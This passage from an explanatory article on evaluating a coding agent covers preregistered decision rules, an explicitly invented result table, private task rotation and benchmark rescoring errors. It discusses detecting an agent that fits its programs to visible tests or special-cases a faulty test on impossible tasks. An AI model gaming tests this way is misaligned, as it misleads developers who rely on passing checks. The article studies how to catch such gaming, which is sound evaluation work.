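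With 100 sister tasks, the margin of error is about 9 points. If the agent's true success rate is 65%, the evaluator has roughly a 90% chance of getting a confidence interval entirely above 50%. The same plan would be poor at ranking agents with similar success rates. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a game-programming benchmark with 84 tasks and 16 attempts at each, can reliably detect differences of 9.2 points or more between a typical pair of models.

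The time limit needs as much care as the number of tasks. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found that more than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ran out of time. Giving agents up to 32 times as long removed most of a 20-point gap between two harnesses running GPT-5.4. The evaluator therefore allows two hours per run, far longer than the pilot runs needed, and reruns 20 tasks with twice the time to see whether the score changes.

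Human reviewers read every pass on an impossible task, every run that an automatic judge flags, and every pass that took less than a fifth of the usual number of steps. They also read a random sample of 50 passing and 50 failing sister-task runs without knowing the verdicts. NAAIMES recommends comparing automatic scores with human judgement on a representative sample in this way.

### A decision rule fixed before the run

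The evaluator publishes the rule, with a date, before the first scored run:

1. The result supports the claim if the whole 95% confidence interval for the sister tasks is above 50%, and the success rate is still above 50% after correction for the checker errors that readers found.
2. The result contradicts the claim if the whole interval is below 50%.
3. Otherwise the claim remains undecided, and the evaluator states which condition failed and what further test could settle it.

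*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar three-way rule, and public records show that its authors fixed the rule before the runs. The third outcome makes it harder to present an inconclusive result as a weak success.

The evaluator also has to decide in advance what counts as "no drop" on the renamed variants. A small difference that could be due to chance doesn't prove there is no drop, since a test with few tasks would miss a large one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence bounds, which set the largest difference that still counts as none. In this plan, the whole confidence interval for the drop must lie between −10 and 10 points to count as no drop. The same paper also compares two samples from one model, where any difference must be noise. The evaluator can do this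 with the first and second runs on the base tasks. A clear difference between them would point to a fault in the analysis or the setup.

The published plan should also specify the model version, harness, instructions, time limit and how to treat invalid runs. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a template for such plans and recommends a rule that sets the share of invalid outputs at which researchers abandon a model. Without such a rule, an evaluator could decide after seeing the score whether a run with many crashes should count.

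Publishing a rule doesn't ensure that the analysis follows it. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), the registered rule required a result to hold in both families of models, but the script reported success if any result was high enough. Both rules happened to give the same answer, and the paper discloses the mistake. An evaluator can catch such errors by running the script on made-up results whose correct verdict is known.

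Some changes are unavoidable once a pilot has begun. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) planned for reviewers to examine 200 runs with a certain kind of failure, but its archive contained only 106, so they examined all of them. The paper reports this as a deviation instead of presenting the final design as the original one.

### Reading an invented result

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
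| Base tasks, visible tests | 91% |
| Base tasks, visible and held-out tests | 68% |
| Renamed variants, visible and held-out tests | 67% |
| Counterfactual variants, visible and held-out tests | 63% |
| Sister tasks, visible tests | 89% |
| Sister tasks, visible and held-out tests | 62% (95% interval: 53% to 71%) |
| Impossible tasks passed | 2 of 60 |

The result supports the claim, because the interval for the sister tasks is entirely above 50%. Readers found one wrong program among the 50 passes and two correct ones among the 50 failures, so the corrected rate is still about 62%. The company can expect the agent to repair around six in ten such faults, compared with the nine in ten it would have expected from the visible tests.

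On the base tasks, 69 of the 300 runs passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. This 23-point gap is smaller than the average gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points that SpecBench (Zhao et al.) reports for Claude Code. Recall can't explain the gap, because a correctly recalled fix passes both sets of tests. That leaves three explanations: the agent fitted its programs to the visible tests, it made honest but partial repairs, or the held-out tests reject correct work. If the tests for the base tasks are as sound as those for the sister tasks, the third explanation accounts for only a few of the 69 runs.

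The matrix can't separate the other two explanations. A lookup table and a partial repair get the same verdict in every row except the impossible case. An evaluator comparing the columns as well as the rows would have noticed this before the run.

The missing case is an invoice that needs conversion but no rounding, such as a single line of 40.00 dollars billed in Swiss francs at a rate of 0.85. A partial repair returns the correct 34.00, while the lookup table returns 40.00. The evaluator can write an equivalent case for each affected task and run it on the 69 saved programs, without running the agent again. If most programs pass, the agent usually understood the fault but didn't finish the repair. If most fail, it was probably fitting its work to the tests.

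The agent's score fell by 1 point on the renamed variants, with an interval from −4 to 6. This is within the bounds, so the agent doesn't rely much on familiar names or word-for-word recall. It may still remember what a fix does and adapt it. It scored 6 points lower on the sister tasks than on the base tasks, which could mean that adapted memories helped on the base tasks or that the sister tasks are harder. A human baseline on both sets could show which is more likely, but it wouldn't change the verdict.

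The 5-point drop on the counterfactual variants is inconclusive, with an interval from −1 to 11. The agent may have applied remembered rules, or unusual rules may be harder to follow. Adding equally unusual rules to the sister tasks would help tell these explanations apart.

In both passes on impossible tasks, readers found a special case for the invoice in the changed test. Two out of 60 is 3.3%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.4% and 11.5%. The agent may write special cases only when an honest solution can't pass, or it may also do so when it gets stuck on an ordinary task. The 40-dollar invoice also helps to check this, because a program that special-cases the visible invoices would fail it. Such programs are unlikely to have raised the 62%, since they would have had to pass 40 unseen inputs.

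### Private tasks, rotation and repairs

The evaluator publishes the harness, the grading method and 20 sample tasks, but keeps the sister tasks private. Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing a benchmark's data and code while also preventing contamination, but these aims conflict. One compromise is to let outside reviewers inspect the private tasks under an agreement. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a government programme that also keeps its test data hidden from the models.

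Private tasks don't stay private forever. Whenever the agent uses a model on a company's servers, that company receives the task. The evaluator should therefore get the company to promise not to store the tasks or train on them, and should record every model that has received them. A task counts as exposed if its text or solution becomes public, or if a developer may have trained on it. The evaluator then moves it to the public part and replaces it with a new task. Running one older agent on both the retired tasks and their replacements shows whether the replacements are harder.

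Bercovich advises taking tasks from real problems that someone had to solve, and either writing the instructions by hand or heavily editing a language model's draft. Both practices make sense for the replacements, because an artificial fault may have little to do with the company's work.

Rotation doesn't repair tasks that break. Buchanan and colleagues found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, even though its developers had reviewed the tasks and tested them for exploits before release. Changes in software packages, websites or other outside resources caused faults in twelve of the tasks. The evaluator should therefore run every reference solution each month, which takes little effort and catches most faults of this kind.

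Each repair to a checker needs a public log entry giving the fault, the change, the date and the person who approved it. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), which describes an automatic auditor, recommends human approval because a repair can change what a task measures. Repairs can also raise or lower scores. When Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on the old and repaired versions of Terminal-Bench, scores changed by up to 12 points and agents moved by up to three places in the ranking. The two weakest agents did worse on the repaired version.

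An old score and a new one are comparable only if they come from the same version of the benchmark. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) tested GPT-4 on a corrected version of its benchmark of office tasks, and the score rose from 49% to 57%. Comparing the old 49% with a newer model's score on the corrected version would overestimate progress by 8 points. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) avoids this problem by giving every release a fixed list of its tasks, code, websites and system images. A correction creates a new release and leaves the old one unchanged.

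### Rescoring old results

If only the checker has changed, the evaluator can regrade the saved programs. If the instruction or the visible tests have changed, the agent has to repeat the task, because it wrote the old program for a different request.

Rescoring can introduce new errors. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, graded old runs from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with newer versions of its checker. In four files, the new code didn't recognise the type of agent and rebuilt the environment without the user's tools. Scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but the program still printed a result. The evaluator should publish the old and new verdicts for each task and read a sample of the changes. If rescoring changes far more verdicts than the repair should affect, the evaluator should explain why before anyone uses the new scores.

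Liu also found that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had graded only 51% of one harness's runs on the airline tasks of τ-bench. It had recorded the rest as failures because grading started only when a conversation ended in a certain way. Grading the missing runs raised the harness's success rate from 30% to 43% on the tasks that use the database. This closed a 13-point gap to a harness written for the benchmark, which shows that the gap came from the grading. Most of the gain came from tasks that pass if the agent leaves the database unchanged, so it is weak evidence of skill.

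The leaderboard's costs were also wrong because the software counted the same model calls twice in 70 of 134 runs. The maintainers confirmed this but had not recalculated the costs by early November 2026. The cost comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues use the same leaderboard, so they warrant caution until the maintainers recalculate the costs.

### What the published report must state

Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their own design. A report on the company's evaluation should include:

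- the claim, its definitions and what the evaluation left out
- the decision rule, its publication date and every later deviation
- the versions of the model, harness, tasks and checker, with the instructions, permissions and time limit
- the number of tasks, programs and runs, and the share of runs that the checker graded
- visible and held-out scores for each kind of case, with intervals that allow for tasks from the same program
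- the results of doing nothing and of the reference solutions
- shortcut rates on impossible tasks, and how often the agent wrongly reported a conflict in an ordinary one
- the checker errors that readers found, and how they chose the runs they read
- cost per run, with a check that the log counts each model call once
- the dates of the tasks and the model, and which models have received the private tasks

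The evaluator could summarise the invented result like this: "The agent repaired 62% of calculation faults in newly written business programs (95% interval: 53% to 71%), which meets the threshold we published before testing. It passed the visible tests in 89% of attempts, so developers should not rely on those tests alone to accept its repairs. It special-cased a faulty test in 2 of 60 impossible tasks. We do not yet know why many repairs that passed the visible tests failed on new inputs."
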